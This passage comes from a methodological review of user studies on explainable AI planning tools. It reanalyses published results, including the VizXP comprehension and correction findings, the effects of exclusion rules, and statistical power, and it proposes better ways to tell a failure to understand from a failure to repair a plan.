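|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

People who could ask questions found significantly better plans for Parent's Afternoon throughout, and for Transport from about 15 minutes onward. In Rovers, they made faster progress at first, but the others caught up. A single measurement at nine minutes would have missed the benefit in Transport.

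Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 for all three problems, even for Rovers, where the final plans were hardly better. Those who could ask questions also tended to be more satisfied with the value they reached, but only one of the paper's four reported comparisons was significant (p = 0.02).

The earlier paper, which covers 40 attempts per problem, comes closest to measuring self-reported understanding. Participants rated how confident they were about which goals they could achieve together. Those with explanations were only slightly more confident, even though they tended to find better plans. From the ratings alone, readers might have concluded that the explanations were equally useful for every problem but taught people little about the conflicts between goals.

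Eifler and colleagues think Rovers required more experience with the tool. Many participants came back for a second or third problem, and in Rovers the returning participants with questions did better than the new ones. By the end, the difference in average value was borderline significant (p = 0.05). But people chose whether to return, and those who did may have been more capable or more interested from the start. Among returning participants, the advantage of having questions was larger than in the whole sample but still not significant.

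Faster access to information may explain part of the benefit in the other two problems. The researchers had computed every conflict beforehand, but the planner computed each new plan during the study, which could take up to about 30 seconds, so asking whether two goals fit together was quicker than trying them. This speed helps users, but the advantage would shrink with a faster planner. Results per revision would help to separate the effect of speed from the effect of better choices.

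### Removing people who asked nothing

Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone who could ask questions but never did, which removed a quarter of the people using the tool for the first time. The group that could not ask questions had no equivalent rule. The researchers also removed people from both groups who had not seriously attempted the task. In the earlier paper, 11 of the 50 people who could ask questions were excluded, as were 2 of the 36 who could not.

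Such a rule can make a useless explanation look helpful. Suppose a quarter of each group makes little effort and reaches 40% of the maximum value, while everyone else reaches 80%. Both groups then average 70%. If researchers remove the low-effort quarter from only the explanation group, that group's average rises to 80%. The true effect in the 2022 study may well be positive, but the published comparison could overstate it.

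As with exclusions at the screening stage, the remedy is to keep everyone in the main comparison. That comparison then measures the benefit of offering explanations, including to people who ignore them. A separate analysis can cover those who asked questions, as long as it does not treat them as comparable to the whole other group.

The earlier paper also tested whether people who asked more questions found better plans. The correlations were about 0.3 in all three problems, but with 20 people in each, none was significant. Even a stronger correlation would have been hard to interpret, since persistent people may both ask more questions and try more combinations.

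### Conversation instead of fixed questions

The 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the same kind of explanation. Sixty-five people chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers built from templates. Another 66 typed questions in their own words or clicked on suggested ones. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) translated their questions for the program that computed the conflicts, and put the program's results into everyday language. Both groups had 15 minutes for a harder version of Parent's Afternoon, with 224 conflicts.

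| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best value (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 (13.8%) | 10 of 66 (15.2%) |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in value was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations), so a large benefit from the language model is unlikely in this task. The times are not very informative because most people in both groups used nearly all of the 15 minutes.

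The language-model group asked half as many questions as the template group but did not receive less information. Someone could ask about all the remaining goals at once, and the program handled this as a separate query for each goal. The group made 41.7 queries per person, nearly twice the number of questions in the template group, so its lower question count would be a misleading sign of efficiency.

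People rated the language-model version higher on every item of the questionnaire, which covered the difficulty of the task and the usefulness of the explanations but not understanding. The difference was significant for the two items on helpfulness, yet the plans these participants made were about as good as those of the template group. Satisfaction can rise regardless of an explanation's quality, so the higher ratings do not make up for the lack of improvement in plan value.

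Fouilhé and colleagues also report a nonsignificant trend toward better plans in fewer revisions, especially early on. They found no significant difference over time either, and suggest that people spent longer on each revision because they were talking to the system. Fewer revisions would still be useful where each new plan takes hours to compute.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions found better plans (*r* = 0.328, p = 0.0068), whereas the template group showed no such relationship (*r* = −0.160, p = 0.20). The researchers take this as a sign that conversation helps people who engage with it, but the same correlation could arise if persistent people both ask more questions and find better plans. When the researchers divided the number of questions by the number of revisions, which partly allows for persistence, the correlation fell to 0.254 but remained significant.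 A better test would randomly assign people to different limits on the number of questions.

The study had no group without explanations, because the 2022 study had already compared explanations with none. But the 2022 study used a much simpler version of Parent's Afternoon, with 25 conflicts. So neither interface has been shown to improve plans on the harder task, and similar scores could mean that both helped or that neither did.

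### Asking people whether they are satisfied

Krarup and colleagues also had people explore alternative plans, but measured the benefit mainly through ratings and written comments. In their 2021 evaluation, 20 volunteers imagined they worked in a warehouse and asked questions about its plan until they felt they understood it. Each question produced an alternative plan. Ten volunteers saw the two plans side by side with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw them without highlighting.

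Participants then filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks how far they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it is complete. The median answer was 4.0 out of 5 with highlighting and 3.0 without. The paper reports a highly significant difference (*t* = 5.57, p ≈ 0.0000001), but this p-value is too small for that *t* with 20 people. One score per person would give a p-value of about 0.00003, while the published value fits roughly 160 data points (both figures are calculated, not reported). The test therefore probably treated each person's answers to several statements as independent. The evidence for greater satisfaction is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

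People with highlighting spent 24.2 minutes on the task and asked 5.1 questions on average, compared with 21.1 minutes and 3.7 questions for the others. As with slow reading, only a test of what they learned could show whether the extra time and questions helped.

The written comments are more informative about what the explanations lacked. Participants found the comparisons useful for seeing how changes affected the plan, but several also wanted the reasons behind the planner's choices. One asked for an explanation "in the format of a sentence". Such comments can guide the design of the next version. But only the group with highlighting answered these questions, so it is unclear whether the other group would have asked for the same things.

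This design can show that people prefer a highlighted comparison and what they would like to add to it, but not that highlighting helps them understand or improve a plan. Krarup and colleagues say they did not try to track how participants' understanding changed. The design also cannot show the value of asking questions, because both groups could ask them.

Liu and colleagues also relied on ratings and comments in their study of home energy schedules. They could have measured plan value by assigning points to each of Alice's requirements, capping her energy bill, and asking participants to find the schedule worth the most points within that cap.

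## Checking whether the disagreement is statistical

In the VizXP study, pictures significantly improved comprehension scores but not the correction ratio. Chance alone could have made one result significant and the other not. Researchers should check this before suggesting that participants understood the explanation but couldn't act on it, because the difference they are trying to explain may not exist.

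### Significant and non-significant results can agree

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, uses an invented example about two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds on average and drug B adds 10. Both estimates have a standard error of 10 seconds, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to be from the true value by chance. Drug A's effect is significant (p = 0.012) and drug B's is not (p = 0.32). But drug A is not significantly better than drug B, because the difference between them is 15 seconds with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, which gives p = 0.29 (calculated).

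P-values vary far more between studies than most readers expect. According to *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two runs of the same experiment could easily give p = 0.2 and p = 0.005, because those results are only 1.1 standard errors apart. The VizXP results, p = 0.303 for correction and p = 0.0223 for comprehension, are less than 1.1 standard errors apart.

Mistakes of this kind can last for decades. Laven and Yang (2025), in *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research*, describe a study of a painkiller for lame cows. The cows' pain thresholds rose significantly with the painkiller but not with a placebo. The study's abstract presented the drug as effective, although a direct comparison had found no significant difference between the two groups. Twenty years later, another paper still cited the study as evidence that such drugs work.

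Kumar and colleagues attributed their non-significant correction result partly to trial and error in the screening task and typos in the repair. These two reasons would explain why pictures helped less with repairs than with answers, but the researchers never tested whether that difference existed.

### The correction result, step by step

With VizXP, 61 of 87 people corrected their plans, compared with 52 of 83 with text. The rest of the table is calculated from these counts.

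| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.7011 − 0.6265 | 0.0746 |
| Standard error | √(0.7011 × 0.2989 / 87 + 0.6265 × 0.3735 / 83) | 0.0723 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.0746 ± 1.96 × 0.0723 | −0.067 to 0.216 |
| Chance of detecting a true difference of this size | Probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − 0.0746 / 0.0723 | About 0.18 |
| People per group for an 80% chance | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7011 × 0.2989 + 0.6265 × 0.3735) / 0.0746² | About 625 |

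The interval runs from about −7 to +22 percentage points, so pictures may have made people slightly worse at repairing plans, or they may have helped one person in five make a repair they wouldn't have made with text. The study therefore doesn't show that pictures fail to help with repairs. Laven and Yang recommend reporting the whole range of effects that fit the data instead of writing "no effect" whenever p exceeds 0.05.

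Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if there is a true effect of a given size. If pictures raise the correction ratio by 7.5 points, a study as large as VizXP has 18% power to detect the improvement. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 625 people in each group after exclusions. Kumar and colleagues excluded 15% of their participants, so they would have needed to recruit about 1,470 people instead of 200 (calculated).

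Their sample gave 80% power only for a difference of about 19 points or more, such as a rise from 63% to 82% (calculated). The fuel study by Vasileiou and colleagues needed only 72 people because it compared an explanation with no explanation and found a difference of 67 points. Two explanations of the same fact will rarely differ by that much.

### Why a pass-or-fail result needs more people

A comprehension score can take eight values, from 0 to 7, whereas a repair either succeeds or fails. Everyone who fails counts the same, however close they came, and losing that information makes a true difference harder to detect.

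Medical researchers face the same problem when they classify patients as "responders" or "non-responders" according to whether a measurement passes some threshold. In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) calculated how many more people this requires. For a small effect, a comparison of average measurements needs 526 people per group for 90% power. A comparison of response rates needs 827 per group if about half the patients respond, 1,204 if about 16% do, and 4,053 if only about 2% do. The number needed rises in the same way as the response rate approaches 100%.

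In the VizXP study, about two thirds of participants repaired their plans. By the same reasoning, a study with that success rate would need about 68% more people if it used a pass-or-fail measure instead of the underlying measurement (calculated). This assumes that the ability to repair a plan is normally distributed.

Partial credit recovers some of the lost information. In the delivery problem, a plan could earn zero points if the package never leaves depot 1, one point if it gets as far as hub 1, two for hub 2 and three for depot 2. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* reports that ordered grades like these reduced the required sample size by up to 40% in earlier medical trials.

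They should still publish the correction ratio. Snapinn and Jiang object mainly to arbitrary thresholds, such as counting a weight loss of 5.1% as a success and one of 4.9% as a failure. The threshold for a valid plan isn't arbitrary, because a package that stops at hub 2 has not been delivered. They can use the grades to test whether one explanation works better, and the ratio to show how much difference it makes in practice.

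### Putting both results on one scale

To compare a gain of 0.64 questions with a gain of 7.5 percentage points, researchers can convert both to standardized differences. For a score, this is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

*d* = (average with VizXP − average with text) / standard deviation.

The VizXP paper doesn't give the standard deviation, but the Kruskal-Wallis statistic, *H* = 5.2252 for 170 people, allows an estimate:

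*r* = √(5.2252 / 170) = 0.175, and *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.356.

For the repairs, the conversion uses odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds are 61/26 with VizXP and 52/31 with text, so the odds ratio is 1.40. Then

*d* = ln(1.40) × √3 / π = 0.185.

This conversion assumes that repair ability follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Other common conversions give values from 0.16 to 0.21 (calculated).

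| Calculated from the published results | Standardized difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Correction ratio | 0.185 | 0.180 | −0.17 to 0.54 |

The estimated effect on comprehension is nearly twice as large, but the two intervals overlap from 0.05 to 0.54. Two effects can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether these effects differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise researchers to compare two effects with a single test.

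The two effects differ by 0.171. The standard error of this difference depends on how strongly the two measures are correlated within each group, since the same people supplied both. If the measures were uncorrelated, the standard error would be √(0.155² + 0.180²) ≈ 0.24 and the p-value for the difference would be 0.47. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.17 and the p-value would be 0.31 (both p-values calculated).

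The gap would be significant only if comprehension scores and correction success had a correlation of at least about 0.87. But when two thirds of people succeed, a pass-or-fail result can't have a correlation above about 0.77 with a normally distributed score (both figures are calculated). The published results therefore don't show that pictures improved comprehension more than correction.

Many studies would find a significant effect on comprehension but not on correction, as the published one did, even if pictures helped equally with both. Suppose the true standardized difference is 0.356 for each measure, so that pictures raise the correction ratio from 63% to 76%. A study of this size would then have about a 63% chance of a significant comprehension result and slightly less than a 50% chance of a significant correction result. Between a quarter and a third of such studies would show the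 published pattern (calculated for correlations of 0.5 and 0 between the two measures).

None of this proves that the two effects are equal. Depending on the correlation, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap is between 0.50 and 0.64, so pictures may have helped much more with answers than with repairs. Standardized differences also depend on test quality, because ambiguous questions add random variation to the scores, which makes *d* smaller even if people learned just as much.

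### Whether a larger sample would make the result significant

Kumar and colleagues write that the correction result would become significant if the ratios stayed the same in a larger sample. This is correct, since at 70.1% against 62.7%, the p-value would fall below 0.05 with about 308 people per group (calculated). They also expect a larger study with a better screening task to find a significant difference. That requires the true difference to be close to the observed one, which is uncertain.

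| True difference in correction ratio, starting from 63% | People per group for 80% power (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 3 points | About 4,000 |
| 7.5 points | About 625 |
| 15 points | About 140 |

All three differences are well within the confidence interval. If the true difference is zero, a study of any size has only a 5% chance of a significant result.

In *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014) calculated how often extra data would make a result significant, allowing for uncertainty about the true effect. Their method treats every effect within a wide range as equally plausible before the study. Applied to VizXP, it gives a 31% chance that doubling the sample would bring the p-value for correction below 0.05, and a 33% chance that the p-value would rise above 0.303. Extending the study to 625 people per group would give about a 63% chance of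 a significant advantage for pictures, rather than the 80% from the power calculation (all calculated).

A more general argument supports the prediction. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* points out that true effects are almost never exactly zero, so a large enough sample will probably make almost any of them significant. But the effect might then favor text, or be too small to be a reason for choosing an interface.

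The comprehension result is also less certain than it looks. An exact repeat of the study would have only about a 59% chance of a significant comprehension result (calculated by the method of Wood and colleagues). The estimate of 0.356 may also be too high. With 170 people, a standardized difference has to reach about 0.30 to be significant (calculated), so if the true effect is 0.2, the study could have found a significant effect only by overestimating it.

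Researchers also can't safely keep adding participants until the result becomes significant. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* explains that each new test is another chance of a false positive. Testing once, doubling the sample and testing again raises the overall false-positive rate from 5% to about 8% (calculated). To settle the VizXP question, researchers should recruit a new sample and fix its size beforehand.

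### Several measures and several subgroups

The published VizXP results compare pictures with text on two measures for four sets of participants, which makes eight comparisons. If pictures had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The actual chance is lower because the sets overlap and the measures are related, but it is still well above 5%.

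The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With the two measures in the published paper, the threshold is 0.025, and the comprehension result passes at p = 0.0223. Kumar and colleagues reported three measures in the earlier version, including correction time. With three, the threshold would be 0.0167, and the result would fail. The correction is stricter than necessary when measures are related, so this doesn't prove the result false. It does show that a result's significance can depend on whether the paper reports everything the researchers measured.

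Researchers who choose a main measure beforehand don't need to lower its significance threshold. Kumar and colleagues did not name a main measure in their prediction.

Comparisons between subgroups also need a direct test. With pictures, the correction ratio was 21 points higher among people with a computer science background and 2 points lower among everyone else. These two effects differ by 23 points, with a standard error of 14, which gives p ≈ 0.11 (all calculated). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the larger improvement among computer scientists indicates VizXP's "usefulness for experienced users", but the correction ratios don't establish that computer scientists benefit more than others.

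### Planning a study that can compare the measures

A new study could use the following procedure. All of the sample sizes are calculated for 80% power.

1. **Name the primary measure before collecting data.** It should match the decision that the study will inform. Someone choosing an interface for people who edit plans should choose the correction ratio, and record the test they will use along with any rules for excluding participants.

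2. **Set the sample size by the least sensitive measure that matters.** If the VizXP estimate is right, about 125 people per group are enough to detect the effect on comprehension. But that sample would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise in the correction ratio from 63% to 73%, which needs about 340 people per group. Researchers should base this calculation on the smallest improvement worth having, since the observed difference in an earlier study may be far from the true one.

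3. **Give each person several correction problems.** With *m* problems and a correlation of ρ between a person's results on any two of them, the required number of people is multiplied by (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*. With four problems and a correlation of 0.3, the 340 people per group fall to about 160. Extra problems help less and less, because no number of them can bring the total below 0.3 × 340, or about 100. The formula assumes that the explanation helps equally with each problem. For the analysis, Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest a mixed-effects model, which separates variation between people from variation within each person's results, but they warn that it is easy to misuse.

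4. **Test the difference between the effects.** Researchers can convert each person's comprehension score and correction score to standard deviations from the overall average, subtract one from the other, and compare the average result between the two groups. This takes the correlation between the measures into account automatically. Kumar and colleagues give an online address for their results, so other researchers may be able to run this test on the VizXP data. Establishing a gap as small as 0.171 would take about 650 people per group if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1,300 if it is zero.

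5. **Allow for every other comparison.** If several measures are equally important, the Holm method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and protects equally well against false positives. With three measures, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that fails. Researchers should list the subgroups beforehand and test whether the effect differs between them. This takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, even when the subgroups are equally large, so most subgroup results can only suggest what to study next.

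## Telling a failure to understand from a failure to act

Researchers cannot tell from group averages whether the people who answered the questions well were the same people who repaired their plans, so they have to compare each participant's comprehension score with that person's repair. If people understand an explanation but still submit faulty plans, the plan editor may need work, and rewriting the explanation would be wasted effort.

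### Four combinations of score and repair

| | Plan corrected | Plan not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High comprehension score | Understood the explanation and used it | Made a slip, couldn't work out a new plan, or knew the rule but couldn't apply it |
| Low comprehension score | Guessed the repair, copied it, or already had a plan that worked | Didn't understand the explanation, or didn't try |

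A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention. In the delivery problem, a participant may decide to fly the package to hub 2 but select depot 2 by mistake. Another participant may know that airplanes land only at hubs but be unable to work out how to get the package from hub 2 to depot 2. Both have a high comprehension score and a faulty plan. A clearer menu would help the first participant but not the second.

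People with a low score and a valid plan are also a mixed group. Some may have understood the explanation but found the questions confusing, and others may have worked out the rule while editing the plan, after answering the questions. A few may have had nothing to correct, like any VizXP participants whose first plan already went through the hubs.

A person's cell also depends on the cutoff researchers choose for a high score. Kumar and colleagues discuss people who answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. The average for all 170 participants was 5.1 (calculated), so a person who scored 5 was about average and may have known everything the repair required. Researchers could avoid this problem by sorting people by their answers to the questions that matter for the repair, such as where airplanes may land, instead of by total score.

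### The 11 high scorers in the VizXP study

Of the 57 people who failed to correct their plans, 11 were high scorers and the other 46 scored 5 or less (calculated). Even if typos caused all 11 of the high scorers' failures, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, that is only about a fifth of the total. Typos could explain more of the failures only if people with lower scores made them too.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 113 successful participants had high scores, so two of the four cells are empty. It also doesn't say how many of the 11 used VizXP and how many used text. Filling in the table for each group would take participant-level data, but the published totals still limit what the missing numbers could be. This table shows three possibilities, all calculated:

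| If this many people scored 6 or 7 | High scorers who corrected their plans | Others who corrected their plans |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 22 of 33 (67%) | 91 of 137 (66%) |
| 85 | 74 of 85 (87%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |
| 113 | 102 of 113 (90%) | 11 of 57 (19%) |

If there had been only 33 high scorers, a high score would have made no difference to the chance of success. There were probably more, because otherwise the other 137 people, none of whom could score above 5, would have had to average at least 4.6. High scorers were therefore probably better at repairing plans, which suggests that the questions and the repair task test some of the same understanding.

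The table also suggests that some people corrected their plans despite a lower score, though Kumar and colleagues do not discuss them. If fewer than 113 people scored 6 or 7, this group was larger than the 11 people who had high scores but did not correct their plans. If 85 people had high scores, for instance, 39 people with lower scores corrected their plans. Some of them may have been lucky, which would make the correction ratio overstate understanding. The comprehension score may also be too low for others, who understood more than their answers showed.

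### Whether typos explain the result

Kumar and colleagues do not report what the 11 people entered. Participants chose actions from a panel in the plan editor, so a "typo" was probably a wrong selection or a forgotten action.

Such slips are plausible because a nine-action plan gives people nine chances to make one, and a single slip can make the whole plan wrong. If people make an unnoticed slip on 2% of the actions they enter, about 17% of those who know the right plan will submit a wrong one (calculated, assuming independent slips). Someone who slips on a comprehension question loses only one point out of seven. The repair stage also had no test button to help people find such mistakes.

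But slips would explain the nonsignificant correction result only if they affected the VizXP group much more than the text group. Suppose that all 11 people had worked out a valid plan and lost it to a slip. Counting them as successes gives these results, depending on which group they were in:

| How many of the 11 used VizXP | VizXP correction ratio | Text correction ratio | p-value (all figures calculated) |
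|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 68.7% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 80.5% | 65.1% | 0.02 |
| 11 | 82.8% | 62.7% | 0.003 |

The difference becomes significant only if at least nine of the 11 used VizXP. The VizXP group probably had more high scorers, so an uneven split is possible. But a split that uneven would also be a reason to suspect that the VizXP editor was causing slips, which would be a fault in the system the study was testing.

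### Whether comprehension is the better measure

Kumar and colleagues' reasoning is circular when they tentatively suggest from the 11 cases that comprehension scores are the more accurate measure. They infer from the high scores that the 11 people understood the explanation, then treat that understanding as evidence that the scores are accurate.

Someone who trusted the correction ratio could instead argue that the 11 people's failure to repair their plans shows they hadn't really understood, and so the questions were too easy. The 11 cases fit both arguments equally well.

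The cases do support the weaker claim that a failed repair doesn't prove a failure to understand. To show that one measure is more accurate, researchers would need a third test of understanding, independent of both. They could then see whether the comprehension score or the first repair better predicts people's results on it.

### Remembering a rule and using it

Educational psychologists distinguish retention (remembering what a lesson contained) from transfer (using it to solve a problem the lesson did not cover). Richard Mayer, whose work on multimedia learning Kumar and colleagues cite, uses both kinds of test. In the delivery problem, the question about where airplanes may land tests retention, and the question about the broken truck tests transfer.

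Repairing the plan falls somewhere between the two. The explanation gives the rule about hubs, and the participant must find a route that follows it, but the cities, vehicles and package are all familiar. Someone who can repeat the rule but can't use it to build a route will score well on retention questions and fail the repair.

Kumar and colleagues cite research in which adding pictures to written instructions improved students' test performance by a median of 89%, but they don't say whether the tests measured retention or transfer. A gain in retention would have given them a reason to expect better answers, but only a gain in transfer would have been much of a reason to expect better repairs.

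A chess experiment found that performance during a lesson can be a poor guide to performance afterward. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people two attacking tactics, the fork and the pin. In up to ten practice puzzles, a program recommended the right move whenever a participant made a mistake. One group received only the move. A second group also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group received the move with an explanation that named the tactic, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried to solve up to five new puzzles without help.

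The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so a person who took two moves and 32 seconds scored 0.125.

| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Names the tactic | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group with empty explanations did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.024). On the test, the group with empty explanations came last and did significantly worse than the group that had learned the tactics (p = 0.024). A study that ended with the practice puzzles would have made the empty explanations look useful. The explanations that named the tactic did not lead to significantly better test scores than no explanation.

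Participants' opinions did not show the difference either. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50) or with the program (p = 0.85), or in how well they thought the program explained its moves (p = 0.21).

The test results are less certain than the p-values make them look. Shymanski and colleagues excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts, or 44% (calculated), including many of the failures. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and the analysis seems to treat each attempt as independent.

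The experiment compared performance with satisfaction rather than comprehension, so its results can't be used to fill in the four-cell table. Shymanski and colleagues have since started asking participants to name the tactic in each test puzzle. With those answers, the researchers could distinguish people who recognize a fork but can't find the move from people who find the move without recognizing the fork.

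### Predicting an AI system's output and changing it

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, came closer to comparing comprehension with action. They had 340 people predict an AI system's output and then try to change it. The system sorted wines or mushrooms into two types using six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content. As an explanation, one group received weights, which they could multiply by the attributes and add up. Another received rules, given as a decision tree that compares one attribute at a time with a threshold, and a third received a mixture of the two.

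Each person first predicted the system's output 40 times and was shown the actual output after each prediction. They then tried 40 times to reverse the output by changing a single attribute. This second task resembles plan repair because people have to work backward from the result they want. The researchers hid the explanation in some trials of both tasks.

People who could see rules for the mushrooms while answering predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see weights. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they managed to change the output. A researcher who tested only prediction would have chosen rules for the mushrooms, although the results of the second task gave no clear reason to choose either. As with VizXP, one significant result and one nonsignificant result do not prove that the effects differ.

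For the wines, people given weights changed the output in 43.6% of their attempts, compared with 26.8% for people given rules (p < 0.001). The rules group had correctly predicted 74.8% of the wine outputs while they could see the rules. Comparing 74.8% with 26.8% doesn't show how much harder it was to change an output than to predict one, because guessing gets 50% of the predictions right and there is no such baseline for the changes.

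Some of the failures may have come from the explanations. They were simplified versions of the AI system that agreed with it on 90% of the examples in the study, so a participant could follow an explanation exactly and still fail. In Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulation of how people reason with the explanations, moving an attribute across a threshold in the wine rules often failed to change the output. They take this as a sign that the rules represented the system's threshold poorly.

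A plan explanation can have the same fault if it omits a fact that the repair depends on. Researchers can check for this before recruiting participants by adding the explanation to the assigned model, having a planner solve the problem in the updated model, and testing whether its plan is valid in the true model. In the delivery problem, adding "an airplane must land at a hub" is enough for the planner to find a plan that works. If a planner can't repair the plan from the explanation, researchers shouldn't blame participants for failing to repair it.

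Forgetting is another possible cause of failure. When Rawshan and colleagues hid the rules, correct predictions fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. The VizXP paper does not say whether the explanation stayed on the screen during the repair. If it didn't, some of the 11 high scorers may have known the rule when they answered the questions but forgotten it while working in the editor.

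People also reuse old solutions. In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while they worked, and some said they were repeating an earlier change. In the simulation of the main study, this shortcut accounted for about 43% of the attempts to change an output with rules and was the least accurate strategy. That figure is an estimate, since nobody asked the 340 participants how they had chosen. In a study that repeats similar planning problems, the same habit would lead people to copy their earlier repairs.

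All of these results come from people who could read the explanations. Another 300 people failed a short screening test on the interface and the explanations, so the 340 participants are only about 53% of those tested (calculated).

### Finding out why a repair failed

Two people can submit the same faulty plan for different reasons, and the final plan alone doesn't show why. Researchers can learn more by asking people what they intended, reading their plans back to them, recording their edits and giving them a new problem.

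To learn what someone intended, researchers can hide the submitted plan and ask the person how the package was supposed to reach depot 2. A participant who selected the wrong destination by mistake will probably still write "fly to hub 2, then use the truck". An answer such as "go through the hubs" shows that the person knows the rule but perhaps not the route, so markers should score rule and route separately. It is better to ask this after the repair, as with other questions about the corrections. In the fuel study, people answered questions before the repair. Matching their answers to their repairs would still be informative, although only three of the 35 people who received the explanation failed.

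The editor can then restate the plan in one sentence per action, such as: "Airplane 1 flies from hub 1 to depot 2. Is this what you meant?" It should not mark any errors, or it would do the same job as the test button. Participants can change whatever they did not intend, and researchers keep both versions. Researchers calculate the correction ratio from the first version, then roughly estimate the number of slips by counting the failures that disappear in the second. This count will miss some slips, because people often see what they meant to enter instead of what they entered. It will also include a few failures by people who only worked out the answer on a second look.

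If researchers log every edit, they can test each intermediate version of the plan in the true model. If one of those versions was valid, the participant had repaired the plan and then broke it again. A participant who never edited the flight to depot 1 probably did not apply the rule at all.

Logs are easier to interpret if researchers write down beforehand which edit each fact in the explanation should lead to. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, propose similar preparation for explanations in general. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and listed 60 actions that the interviewees would take in response to information about an AI system. Many did not involve correcting its output, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. A dispatcher who understood an explanation might likewise phone the driver before changing the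 plan, and a study that accepts only an edited plan would count this as a failure.

To find out who copied or guessed a repair, researchers could reverse the delivery, sending the package from depot 2 to depot 1 with the vehicles starting in their original places. The old nine-action plan would fail at its first step because the package isn't at depot 1. The new delivery takes 11 actions, since each truck has to drive to the package before loading it. Anyone who still believes that airplanes can land anywhere will again be tempted by a four-action plan.

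The results of these checks should differ according to the cause:

| Check | Slip | Unable to plan | Rule not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended repair in words | Describes a valid route | States the rule but no complete route | Still flies to a depot |
| Plan read back | Usually notices the mistake | Is unsure, or accepts the plan | Accepts the plan |
| Log of edits | One wrong or missing action in a sound plan | Many changes, with errors of different kinds | Leaves the forbidden flight in place |
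| New problem | Usually succeeds | Obeys the rule but fails elsewhere | Uses a forbidden flight again |

These are tendencies, so one check can mislead. Someone who leaves out the final unloading may have forgotten it, or may think that a package counts as delivered once the truck arrives. The description in words would help researchers tell which. Researchers should also give the checks to people who repaired their plans, since otherwise they would miss those who succeeded by guessing.

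The new problem could also serve as the third test for deciding whether the comprehension score or the first repair better measures understanding. But if participants solve it in the same editor, the comparison will favor the first repair, because people who struggle with the editor will do badly on both the repair and the new problem. Having them explain the new plan aloud to a researcher would remove that advantage.
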